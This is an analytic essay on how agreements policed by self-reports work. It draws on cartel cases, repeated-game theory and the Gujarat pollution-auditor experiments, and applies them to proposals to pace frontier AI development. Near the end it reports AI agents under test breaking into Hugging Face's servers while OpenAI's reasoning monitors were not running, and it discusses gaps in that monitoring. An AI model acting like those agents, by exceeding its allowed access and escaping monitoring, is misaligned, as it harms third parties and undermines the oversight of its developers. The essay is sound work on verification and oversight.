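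Their assumption that total demand doesn't depend on price is also open to dispute. They argue that lysine is such a small part of the cost of animal feed that buyers hardly react to its price. Ajinomoto told the European Commission the opposite, saying that feed makers use computers to find the cheapest recipe and switch to soybean meal when lysine becomes expensive. Ajinomoto had reason to exaggerate, because it was trying to show that its cartel had done little harm. But the Commission's own description of the market also says that lysine use swings as other prices change. If those swings surprised the producers, a low total would have been weaker evidence of lying.

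Outside competition caused the citric acid cartel more trouble. The members' share of the world market fell from around 70 percent in 1991 to 52 percent in 1994, largely because of cheap Chinese exports. The other members also repeatedly accused Jungbunzlauer of selling below the agreed prices. By May 1995, the cartel was "in total disarray", in ADM's words, although the members were still exchanging their monthly sales figures. The payments in the model would have removed Jungbunzlauer's motive to undercut, but the real compensation was negotiable. The European Commission notes that the companies argued intensely over the amounts and didn't compensate for every ton.

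The lysine cartel's reporting system lasted only about 18 months before the FBI raids. Sewon left the quota scheme before the end, stopped reporting for a time in 1994, resumed, and stopped again in 1995. It still attended meetings where it heard the other companies' figures.

The model therefore shows how cartels like these could work, but not that most agreements policed by self-reports succeed. Harrington and Skrzypacz started from cartels that had lasted long enough for the authorities to catch them, then looked for a strategy that would explain the members' behaviour. Groups that quarrelled over quotas at their first meeting and never met again left little to study. Even where the condition on demand holds, the model has another equilibrium in which the firms compete and report nothing.

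### Proving a sale and proving there was none

The model assumes that firms report their sales without evidence. In practice, a cartel can ask a firm that claims to have sold 1,000 tons for its invoices, or for a list of customers the other firms can call. This makes it hard to invent sales but, as Harrington and Skrzypacz point out in a footnote, it doesn't help against a firm that hides them. A firm that sold 1,000 tons can hand over genuine invoices for 900 and withhold the rest. The model needs a lottery based on the total because invoices can't prove that a firm made no further sales.

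An AI developer's test runs have the same asymmetry, because authentic logs can prove that the developer ran a test but not that it ran no others.

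## The graphite cartel: comparing unverifiable reports, and what carries over to AI developers

The lysine and citric acid producers told one another how much each had sold. The producers of isostatic graphite, a fine-grained carbon for casting dies and machine-tool electrodes, shared only their combined sales. They passed around a pocket calculator, and each company secretly added its own sales. Everyone saw the total and could work out its own market share, but not anyone else's. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, take this account from the economist Joseph Harrington, who found it unclear why the companies wanted the secrecy, or how well they could enforce an agreement without knowing one another's shares.

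According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision Of 17/12/2002 relating to a proceedings under Article 81* (2002), the cartel ran from July 1993 to February 1998. At its first meeting, in Gotenba, Japan, a manager from the German company SGL told the others a similar arrangement for graphite electrodes had raised prices by 50 percent. The companies aimed to raise their own prices by 20 percent. One member later said they had also agreed in principle to freeze their market shares, but another remembered them discussing a freeze nine months later without agreeing on one. By November 1994, according to one member's notes, the group had confirmed the "share freeze concept" again.

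A company needs to know the market's total sales to tell whether it is keeping to its frozen share. The calculator supplied that total, but a company could hide its cheating by entering false sales. Suppose companies A, B and C have frozen shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent in a market of 1,000 tons, and A secretly undercuts B and takes 30 tons of its sales. B now sells 270 tons. If A enters its true sales of 330 tons, the total is 1,000, and B sees that its share has fallen to 27 percent. If A enters 230 tons instead, the total is 900, and B's 270 tons appear to be exactly 30 percent. C's 400 tons appear to be 44 percent, so C believes its share has grown.

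The calculator would not expose A's false entry. Most self-reports by AI developers are just as hard to check, but economists have found that parties to an agreement can sometimes learn something by comparing reports that none of them can verify.

### When each firm sees different evidence

In Green and Porter's model, all the firms see the same low price and start a price war together. Under private monitoring, they have no such common signal. Matsushima and Kandori (1998) point out in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* that a firm with low sales may suspect that a rival has cut its price while the other firms suspect nothing.

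Suppose three honest firms each have a 5 percent chance of an unlucky month, independently of one another. At least one will have an unlucky month about 14 percent of the time, and in 95 percent of those cases only one will. If that firm responds by cutting its price, the others will see an attack they can't explain. If it does nothing, a real cheat would go unpunished. And if it believes the others are keeping to the agreement, it should attribute the month to luck and carry on, which makes its threat to punish cheating hard to believe.

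The firms can clear up this confusion by announcing their evidence, because they can then all act on the same announcements. Matsushima and Kandori constructed agreements in which firms voluntarily report what they have seen. They proved that sufficiently patient firms can then sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than it would be under punishment. Economists call such a result a folk theorem. Olivier Compte proved a similar one in the same year.

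Both results require the firms to be able to detect one another's breaches. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) notes that the conditions for this can hold only with at least three parties, roughly because a third party's evidence can show which of the other two cheated.

The folk theorems also concern parties that care about the distant future almost as much as the present. In 2015, Takuo Sugaya proved that parties this patient can cooperate under very general conditions without communicating. His result left open whether communication makes a difference to parties with ordinary patience.

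### Reports that check each other

Awaya and Krishna answer this by first setting an upper limit on what firms can achieve without communicating. They measure the quality of monitoring with a number η, the most that one firm's breach can change the probability of anything its rivals might observe. If a secret price cut raises a rival's chance of a poor month from 50 to 52 percent and has no larger effect on what the rival sees, η is 0.02.

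The rival can react only to what it sees, so under any punishment rule the breach raises the chance of punishment by at most η = 0.02. In the deterrence condition used for the lysine cartel, g ≤ δ(d − f)W, this increase is d − f, where d and f are the chances of punishment with and without a breach. If cooperation is worth v = 2 a period and δ is 0.95, its total value W is at most 40, so no rule could deter a breach worth more than 0.95 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.76.

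Awaya and Krishna prove a more general limit of their own. Without communication, firms can earn only what they would get from an almost stable outcome if they played a single round, where "almost" depends on η and δ. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, poor monitoring therefore leaves the players with little more than they would get if both cheated.

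In a 2016 paper, Awaya and Krishna modeled two firms that compare sales reports. After every period, each firm reports its sales as "high" or "low", and nobody checks whether the report is true. The firms keep their prices high if the two reports match, and a price war follows if they differ.

This works when the firms' sales rise and fall together as long as they charge the same price. A firm with high sales can then be fairly sure that its rival's sales were high too, so telling the truth gives it the best chance of matching its rival's report. If a firm secretly cuts its price, its sales become a much weaker guide to its rival's. It can still lie, but it has to guess what the rival will report and is more likely to guess wrong.

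The 2019 paper extends the idea to any number of players. The players report what they saw, a formula combines the reports into a single score, and a low score makes punishment more likely. Awaya and Krishna also show that comparing reports wouldn't help if a breach made the firms' evidence more closely related instead of less.

### How much a comparison can deter

Putting numbers on the two-firm scheme shows how much these reports can deter. Suppose each firm reports "high" when its sales are above their usual median, and that when both keep to the agreement their sales (or the logarithms of their sales) follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. Honest reports then match with probability

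1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = 0.95, that is about 0.90, so honest firms still start a price war about one period in ten.

Suppose also that a breach removes the correlation completely. If the rival were equally likely to make either report, the two firms' reports would differ half the time. But the cheat's price cut has taken some of the rival's sales, so the rival is a little more likely to report "low". If the cheat also reports "low", the reports match slightly more than half the time, so d is just under 0.5.

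Putting d = 0.5 into the deterrence condition, with v = 2 and δ = 0.95 as before, gives an upper limit on the breaches that the comparison can deter:

| Correlation of honest firms' sales, ρ | Chance that honest reports match | Value of cooperation, W | Largest breach deterred, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 21.6 | 9.3 |
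| 1.00 | 100% | 40.0 | 19.0 |

If the firms detected every breach and had no false alarms, they could deter breaches worth up to 38. By comparing reports, they can deter breaches worth only up to about 5.2 when the correlation is 0.95. Even with perfect correlation the limit is 19, because a cheating firm that guesses blindly is right half the time. These figures are only illustrative, since they combine Awaya and Krishna's reports with a simpler model of punishment that Awaya and Krishna didn't use. Still, exchanging one word each period raises the limit nearly sevenfold from the 0.76 that the firms could deter without communicating.

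When the temptation to breach is smaller, the firms can also punish less often. If a breach is worth 2, they need to punish only about 18 percent of mismatches, chosen by lottery. Cooperation is then worth about 30 to each firm, three quarters of what it would be worth without false alarms.

The scheme also depends on how much a cheating firm can still infer about its rival. If the correlation fell to 0.5 after a breach instead of to zero, the cheating firm could match its rival's report about two thirds of the time. The largest breach the firms could deter would then fall from 5.2 to about 3.

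Reports that can't be verified when they are made are more useful if they can be checked later. Spector (2020) observes in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* that members of several cartels reported their sales every week or month, while reliable figures became available about a year later. In the copper plumbing tubes cartel, for example, members could check one another's earlier reports against import statistics.

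Early reports help in such a market, even though a firm that undercuts its rivals could also lie about its sales until the statistics appear, because lying is easier to prove than undercutting. Low sales might be the result of undercutting or bad luck, but a report that contradicts the official figures is certainly false. The firms can therefore threaten a price war over any lie, and if the threat works they never have to carry it out. Honest reports then let them quickly shift sales back to a firm that has lost some by chance. Spector's firms do this without paying one another, unlike those in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model. The later figures only need to show the market total, not each firm's sales.

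### Why a cartel might prefer to know less

Like the graphite producers with their calculator, producers of plasterboard, copper tubes and low-density polyethylene kept their individual figures from one another, sending them to an intermediary that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky offer a reason. More information helps a cartel's members detect breaches and choose the best price for current conditions, but it also helps a potential cheat see when and where cheating would be most profitable.

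The last effect can dominate when each member keeps to its own territory. Suppose that invading a rival's home market brings in 4 when demand there is weak and 16 when it is strong, and that these are equally likely. The rival always notices an invasion, and its response costs the invader 12. A firm that doesn't know the state of demand expects an invasion to bring in 10, which is less than 12, so it stays at home. If the members share detailed sales figures, the firm can see when demand is strong and invade for 16, so the agreement fails even though every invasion is detected.

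The graphite producers had a similar worry. In 1994 they debated whether to admit another Japanese company, NSC, to their working meetings. Some feared, according to the European Commission, that NSC would note the names of distributors and customers and use them for its own business, but the producers invited it anyway.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation fits this cartel only partly. Its members hadn't withdrawn to their home markets, since the Commission ranks the Japanese company Toyo Tanso second in European sales of graphite blocks. They also exchanged shipment records at a meeting in Paris in 1993, so they didn't always keep such information private. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the statistical link between divided markets and coarse information as weak, and their main theorem assumes that firms can see an invasion of their own market. Where breaches are hard to detect, more information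 may still be better on balance.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later.

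In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further by proposing that developers accept embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why the developers want to act together. AI might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a developer or country that slows down alone risks falling behind. Experts Nolan consulted said that developers therefore want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once, with a way to verify the slowdown.

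A pact to slow down would have the structure of a cartel agreement, with limits on training in place of limits on sales. Awaya and Krishna, Sugaya and Wolitzky, and other economists have studied cartels, but applying their results to AI developers requires some guesses about what the developers can observe.

Developers can learn about one another without relying on self-reports. They can test a rival's model as soon as it is released, and they can track chip orders and data centre construction. They also hire one another's staff. Some of this evidence is public, so developers wouldn't always face the confusion that comes from private monitoring.

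The evidence is noisy, however. A rival whose benchmark score jumps may have broken a limit on training, found a better algorithm, or just changed its harness. A new data centre may serve customers rather than train models. And rivals may never see some models. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI disclosed that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype, more capable than Sol, that it had never meant to release.

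Comparing reports as Awaya and Krishna suggest would probably do little to expose a secret training run. A price cut immediately takes sales from rivals and weakens the link between the firms' sales. A secret training run has no comparable effect on what other developers see. Their own research goes on as before, so η is close to zero until the resulting model appears.

The method looks more promising for checking whether developers do the testing they promised. Awaya and Krishna mention situations where parties gather information about the same unknown fact and their findings are more closely related when all of them make an effort. Two developers could test the same model for the same danger and submit their results simultaneously. If both test carefully, their results should be similar. A developer that skipped the work would have to guess what the other had found. Comparing the results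 therefore bears on the first of the five questions, whether the test took place.

But guessing is easy if the answer is nearly always the same. Suppose careful testers find 95 percent of models safe. A developer that reports "safe" without running any tests will disagree with a careful tester only 5 percent of the time, and two careful testers might disagree almost as often by mistake. Guessing would be harder if developers instead reported detailed scores, or whether the model scored above or below the median of recent models. A developer could still guess from the model's other benchmark results, so the comparison would work best for abilities that other benchmarks predict poorly.

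Spector's argument also carries over in part. When a developer reports on a model that it later sells, outsiders can eventually test the model and expose a false report about its abilities. This should make early reports on such models more believable, if the other signatories would punish a lie. But the argument doesn't apply to models that a developer never releases, or to results that it left out of its report.

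For computing power, chip makers' sales figures might serve as the delayed total. If signatories reported far fewer chips than the makers had shipped to them, someone must have lied. This check would require signatories to report all their chips, including those used for customers, and they would still need a way to show what the chips were doing.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's warning about shared information also applies to AI developers. A developer that learns of a rival's failed training run knows it is a good time to speed up its own work. Technical details can also help a rival catch up, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Signatories might therefore prefer to send their figures to an intermediary that announces only whether everyone stayed within the limits. But the intermediary would need to check the figures, because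 otherwise a developer could enter false ones as safely as the graphite producers could in their calculator.

### Few rounds and lasting leads

Cartels can punish a cheat month after month, but a pact among developers might cover only a handful of major models, so there would be fewer rounds in which to punish one. A discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to expecting 20 more rounds, counting the current one. If the developers expect only six, the equivalent discount factor is about 0.83, and the largest breach that the two-firm comparison can deter falls from 5.2 to about 2.6. Deterrence would be weaker still if everyone knew which round was the last. Nobody would have a reason to cooperate in that round, so the threat to end cooperation would not deter cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

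The deterrence condition also assumes that a cheater still needs the agreement after it cheats. A lysine producer that sold too much in March faced lower prices in April. But a developer that secretly trained a much better model might use it to speed up its research and stay ahead permanently. It would then lose little or nothing if the agreement ended, and even certain detection wouldn't deter it unless the others found out in time to respond.

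Leading and trailing developers may disagree about whether the pact is worth having, because freezing everyone's position would keep the leader ahead. The lysine producers had the same quarrel when Sewon demanded a larger quota, but they had a way to compensate members who fell short of their quotas. Developers have no such system. A signatory that exceeded its training limit could in principle give computing power to the others, but competition law might not allow it, and the signatory would still keep what it learned from the extra training.

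These differences suggest that comparing self-reports would deter developers less than it deterred cartel members. But developers can lawfully get help from outsiders, whereas a cartel can't invite the government to inspect its members' books. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government help, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reports.

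### How long two governments could keep a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled an agreement to pause AI development between two governments rather than companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long such a pause can last before one side finds it worthwhile to cheat. The question is relevant to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

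One country starts six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their models but continue their safety research, and each pays for monitoring. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has until the follower catches up to find out and respond.

A follower that starts cheating as soon as the pause begins takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because it gets most of its early progress by copying the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. But the model assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power, so it catches up faster, even though neither country's AI has improved by then.

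Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A cheat that the other side discovers in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. Let m be the average number of discoveries per month that the monitoring would produce, and w the number of months available. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

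m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

At that level of monitoring, the other side discovers cheating in time in only 32 percent of cases. This is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from honesty.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5. In Gan's example monitoring costs 27m, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet when w is 6.89 months. Once the follower can catch up faster than that, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth:

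| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed, m | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement holds through month 18.9. If both countries also do the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement holds through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, the countries never agree. Even the longest of these agreements is much shorter than Plan A's five years.

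Countries that are more evenly matched have less time before the follower catches up. A follower six months behind in capability but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring. If leading AI companies are at least this close to one another, the same logic suggests they would need cheaper or faster monitoring than the governments in Gan's game. Gan doesn't apply the game to companies, so this is an inference.

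The months are only illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, and other inputs change the answer a great deal. When Gan replaces the example's assumed risks with those of the scenario behind the model, in which unrestrained development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by restarting such a dangerous race, so its threat to do so isn't credible. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 25 percent, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

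The model also treats being overtaken as decisive. But in its own calibration, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after the scheduled end of the pause, so a temporary lead is worth having only if the follower can use it before then.

For comparison with the cartels, the most important assumption in Gan's model is that every discovery is true and public. The governments never restart the race because of a false alarm, and they never disagree about what the evidence shows. Allowing for either problem would probably end the agreement sooner. A 32 percent chance of discovery also protects the countries only if it discourages cheating, because a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take an m of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

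### Honest with one another

Comparing reports may keep the signatories of an agreement honest with one another without telling the public anything. The lysine producers' monthly reports helped them overcharge feed makers, who never saw the figures. The firms in Awaya and Krishna's model need to know only whether their one-word reports match. Similarly, an intermediary could tell the signatories of an AI agreement that everyone had complied without publishing any test results.

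The signatories may also share an interest in hiding what their models can do. Suppose all the leading models can give substantial help with building a biological weapon, and admitting it would bring costly safeguards or a new law. Each developer would prefer a test that its model fails. They could agree on one with tasks too hard for any current model, run it properly, and exchange accurate results. Their reports would match every time, and the agreement rewards matching reports whether or not they describe the danger.

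## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: what changes when the firm no longer pays its auditor

An outside checker can make a self-report believable to both the public and the other signatories if the checker has no reason to please the company it checks. The lysine producers saw this problem when they argued over whose accountants would examine their sales. Some of the best evidence on how much the checker's independence matters comes from factories in western India, where four economists changed who chose and paid the auditors.

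Gujarat has had outside pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered the state's pollution regulator to set them up. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors knew that a plant that disliked their findings could hire someone else the next time. By 2009 the regulator doubted the reports and asked researchers for help, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies.

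### The experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, in visits the researchers called backchecks. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the backchecks earned more.

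J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* compares audit reports under the old system with backchecks at the plants. Twenty-nine percent of the reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust and soot from a chimney, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit, while the backchecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also placed nearly three quarters of plants just below the limit, where the backchecks found only 19 percent.

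A clean report on particulates was therefore almost no evidence that a plant complied. Even if all 7 plants in 100 that auditors reported as violators really were violators, 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports, or 56 percent, also broke the limit. The rate among all plants was 59 percent, so a clean report should have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of a violation by only 3 points.

The reported readings clustered just below the limit. An auditor who wants to please a client needs a passing number, and at a dirty plant a number slightly under the limit is more believable than a very low one. With a few hundred reports and no backchecks, a regulator could have noticed that far too many plants were narrowly compliant, but it couldn't have told which reports were false.

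Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false reading, according to J-PAL. If the 29 percent of reports that falsely showed compliance fell by the same proportion, the new share would be about 6 percent. The plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. This would be expected if plants had been ignoring the limit because they knew the regulator would never hear about it.

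J-PAL says pollution fell by 28 percent, while the paper reports a fall of 0.21 standard deviations, averaged over several pollutants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a typical plant only modestly, from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The two figures can both be right if a few very dirty plants make the standard deviation of emissions larger than the average, but the paper's figure is safer to use.

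### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, backchecks or the accuracy bonus. The bonus began a year after the rest, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, because auditors may have learned more about the new system in the meantime.

Low fees may also explain some of the false reports. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and J-PAL estimates that a complete one cost 40,000. An auditor who did all the measurements at that price would have lost about 16,000 rupees each time, even with a client who wanted the truth. If some auditors skipped tests to save money, a higher fee might have reduced false reporting without any change in who paid.

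The parts probably need one another, though. If plants still chose their auditors, they could choose lenient ones wherever the fee came from. Random assignment and a generous fee would remove the motive to please the plant, but an auditor could still collect the fee and invent the readings without visiting the plant. The backchecks deter this if the penalty for getting caught is large enough.

As a rough illustration, suppose a full audit costs the auditor 40,000 rupees, the fee leaves a profit of 5,000, and an independent team checks one audit in five. An auditor who invents the readings saves 40,000 rupees and has at most a one-in-five chance of being caught, so the penalty has to be at least 200,000 rupees to deter this. That is the profit on 40 honest audits, so expulsion from the scheme would be a weak threat to an auditor who expected only 20 more assignments. The regulator could strengthen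 the threat by checking more often or by paying a higher fee, which would give auditors more to lose.

Backchecks can also raise false alarms. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so a reading that differs from the second team's doesn't prove that the auditor lied. The regulator can reduce this risk by judging each auditor on many readings. If honest errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the backcheck, ten readings in a row would all be too low by chance about once in a thousand times. Using many readings therefore gives the regulator a high chance of catching a dishonest auditor and a low chance of punishing an honest one, which the cartels had trouble achieving together.

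### More inspections, and a reform that aged

More checking does not always improve compliance much. The same four economists ran another experiment with an Indian environmental regulator whose rules plants widely ignored, and got a much weaker result than in the auditor experiment. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often.

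The researchers favour the explanation that the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' model, a targeted inspection cut pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. Random selection is useful for assigning auditors because it stops plants from choosing their own, but it is a bad way to choose which plants to inspect if the regulator has any idea which ones pollute most.

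The original reform has also had a mixed record outside the experiment. Gujarat extended it across the state in 2015. Software assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's account of the state-wide scheme describes these two features in detail but does not mention routine backchecks or bonuses for accuracy.

A few years later, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined audit reports from 26 large plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19, and published its findings in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat. The plant auditors' chimney readings didn't match those in the regulator's inspection reports or from the plants' continuous monitors. Only six of the reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got it wrong because the auditor hadn't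 converted the units for two of the gases. The regulator hadn't asked the auditors for the missing estimates, and it kept the reports from the public. The national auditor concluded that these gaps defeated the purpose of the scheme.

The review doesn't show that the reform failed, because it covered only 26 plants, had no comparison group, and didn't specify whether the mismatched readings were too low or just different. The audits may still have been much better than before 2015. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to the concentration of pollution, not the total, which makes the missing totals less serious.

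Random assignment of auditors does not fix unconverted units, which are a different problem from corruption. Someone has to read the reports and send the bad ones back, and the regulator was poorly placed to do so. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had issued under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In 2018 the state also abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts.

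### Carbon credits and Korean accounts

Audited parties commonly pick and pay their auditors elsewhere, including in the market for carbon offsets, which are credits a company buys to claim that someone else has cut emissions on its behalf. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. Verra, the largest registry of these credits, approves auditors, and 64 percent of its approved auditors still active at the end of 2024 had validated at least one of the 95 projects.

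The figure sounds worse than it is, because an auditor that wrongly passes one project in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of passing at least one bad project over 100 validations. The study shows that the problem extends beyond a few rogue firms, but not how often auditors get it wrong. Coglianese and Giles blame the way auditors are hired, and Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) quotes them citing unconscious bias as well as money. If they are right, penalties for lying won't be enough, because a biased auditor may believe its own report.

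South Korea has tried a reform closer to Gujarat's for company accounts. Since 2019, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years has had to accept one the regulator chooses for the next three. Researchers cannot remeasure a past year's profit with a standard instrument, so they rely on indirect signs of manipulation. The usual sign is discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

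Several studies support having the regulator choose the auditor. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) found that, under an earlier version of the rule, companies with assigned auditors had lower discretionary accruals than companies that chose freely. Kim and Kim linked the 2019 system to better reporting, measured by how much companies appeared to smooth their profits from year to year. Auditors were not assigned at random in either study, so the companies may have differed in other ways.

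Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that the discretionary accruals of companies due for an auditor assigned by the regulator fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before the new auditor arrived. The companies argue that the prospect of losing their old auditor caused the improvement, and that it didn't matter who chose the new one. They have an interest in saying so, because audit fees have surged under the system, as Ji notes in *Four Years of Accounting Reform*. But the assigned auditor can't have improved accounts it hadn't yet examined. The old auditors and their clients probably grew more careful because a new auditor would soon review their work. If so, the prospect of that review had some of the same effect as Gujarat's backchecks.

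### Testing a model twice

The lesson about selection applies most directly to AI. A developer that chooses its outside evaluator can favour one that is quick, cheap or lenient, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be all three. Signatories could instead pay into a common fund and let a neutral body assign evaluators at random. The later inspection experiment suggests that this body should use its judgement, rather than chance, to decide which models to examine most closely, such as those near a threshold. A few random checks would still be useful, because its suspicions will sometimes be wrong.

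Developers can also influence evaluators by controlling access to their models. Some evaluators already refuse payment from the companies they test but still depend on them for access. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not help if a developer could turn away an evaluator it disliked, or give one team two weeks and another three days. Those evaluators would also need a right of access to the models.

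Low audit prices like those in Gujarat would also be a risk in AI evaluation, because an evaluator short of time or money can get too low a score without making anything up. A pollution auditor who skipped the measurements had to make up a number, which a backcheck could expose.

Backchecks are harder to interpret for AI tests than for pollution audits. Two teams measuring the same chimney can use the same standard instrument and units, and the limit is fixed by law. When teams test a model for hacking skill, they may both work honestly but use different tasks, harnesses and prompts. The harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points, and a gap that size between an evaluator and a backchecker would not show who was at fault.

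Fixing the tasks, harness and budget in advance would make the scores comparable, but it would also make the second test repeat any blind spot in the first. A bonus for agreeing with the second team has a similar drawback, since evaluators would learn to report whatever others usually find.

A different rule may work better for dangerous abilities. A genuine success shows that a model has at least that much ability, so the higher of two honest scores is closer to the truth. A second team could repeat the evaluation with the same time and access but free to use its own methods, and the first evaluator would earn the bonus if the second team's score was not much higher. An evaluator who had barely tried would probably lose the bonus. No one seems to have tested such a scheme, and it would be expensive because each backcheck is a full evaluation.

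An AI model is in one respect easier to check than factory emissions, because the developer can keep an exact copy of what the first team tested. Emissions from the day of the audit are gone by the time a second team arrives. A second team could examine the copied model months later, with methods that didn't exist at the time of the first test. The developer would have to keep both the copy and the software around it, and someone would have to confirm that it was the same model.

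The supply of evaluators is a harder limit. Assigning auditors by lottery works when many of them can do the job. If only three teams can run a serious test for biological weapons risk, and one already works with the developer, the lottery chooses between two, and the other must do the backcheck. There are also too few models to produce the statistical evidence that exposed the Gujarat auditors. Hundreds of plants just under a limit form a visible cluster, but four or five models just under a threshold could be a coincidence.

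Finally, the plants in Gujarat had to submit to an audit, and the regulator could punish them. More honest reports led to cleaner air because a bad report could bring a penalty. A developer in a voluntary agreement can refuse the evaluator it is randomly assigned, or release its model despite an accurate and alarming report.

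## The Hugging Face investigation: outside evaluators inside AI developers

Developers in a voluntary agreement decide whether to let outside evaluators in. OpenAI let in three in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) it was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluators' report is unusually open about what outsiders can establish inside a developer and what they must take on trust.

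Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI knew about it, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI has automated monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't run them on these tests.

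*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) contrasts this gap with OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1 percent of its agents' traffic goes unmonitored. The statement may well be accurate, but a company that ran 50 million agent sessions could leave almost 50,000 unmonitored and stay below 0.1 percent, and only about 700 agents took part in this attack. Readers need to know which sessions a developer leaves unmonitored as well as how many.

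### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the evaluators each published a report on 26 August. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, carried out the outside investigation. METR and Redwood both published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). The investigators' agreement with OpenAI, reached on 29 July, gave them two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

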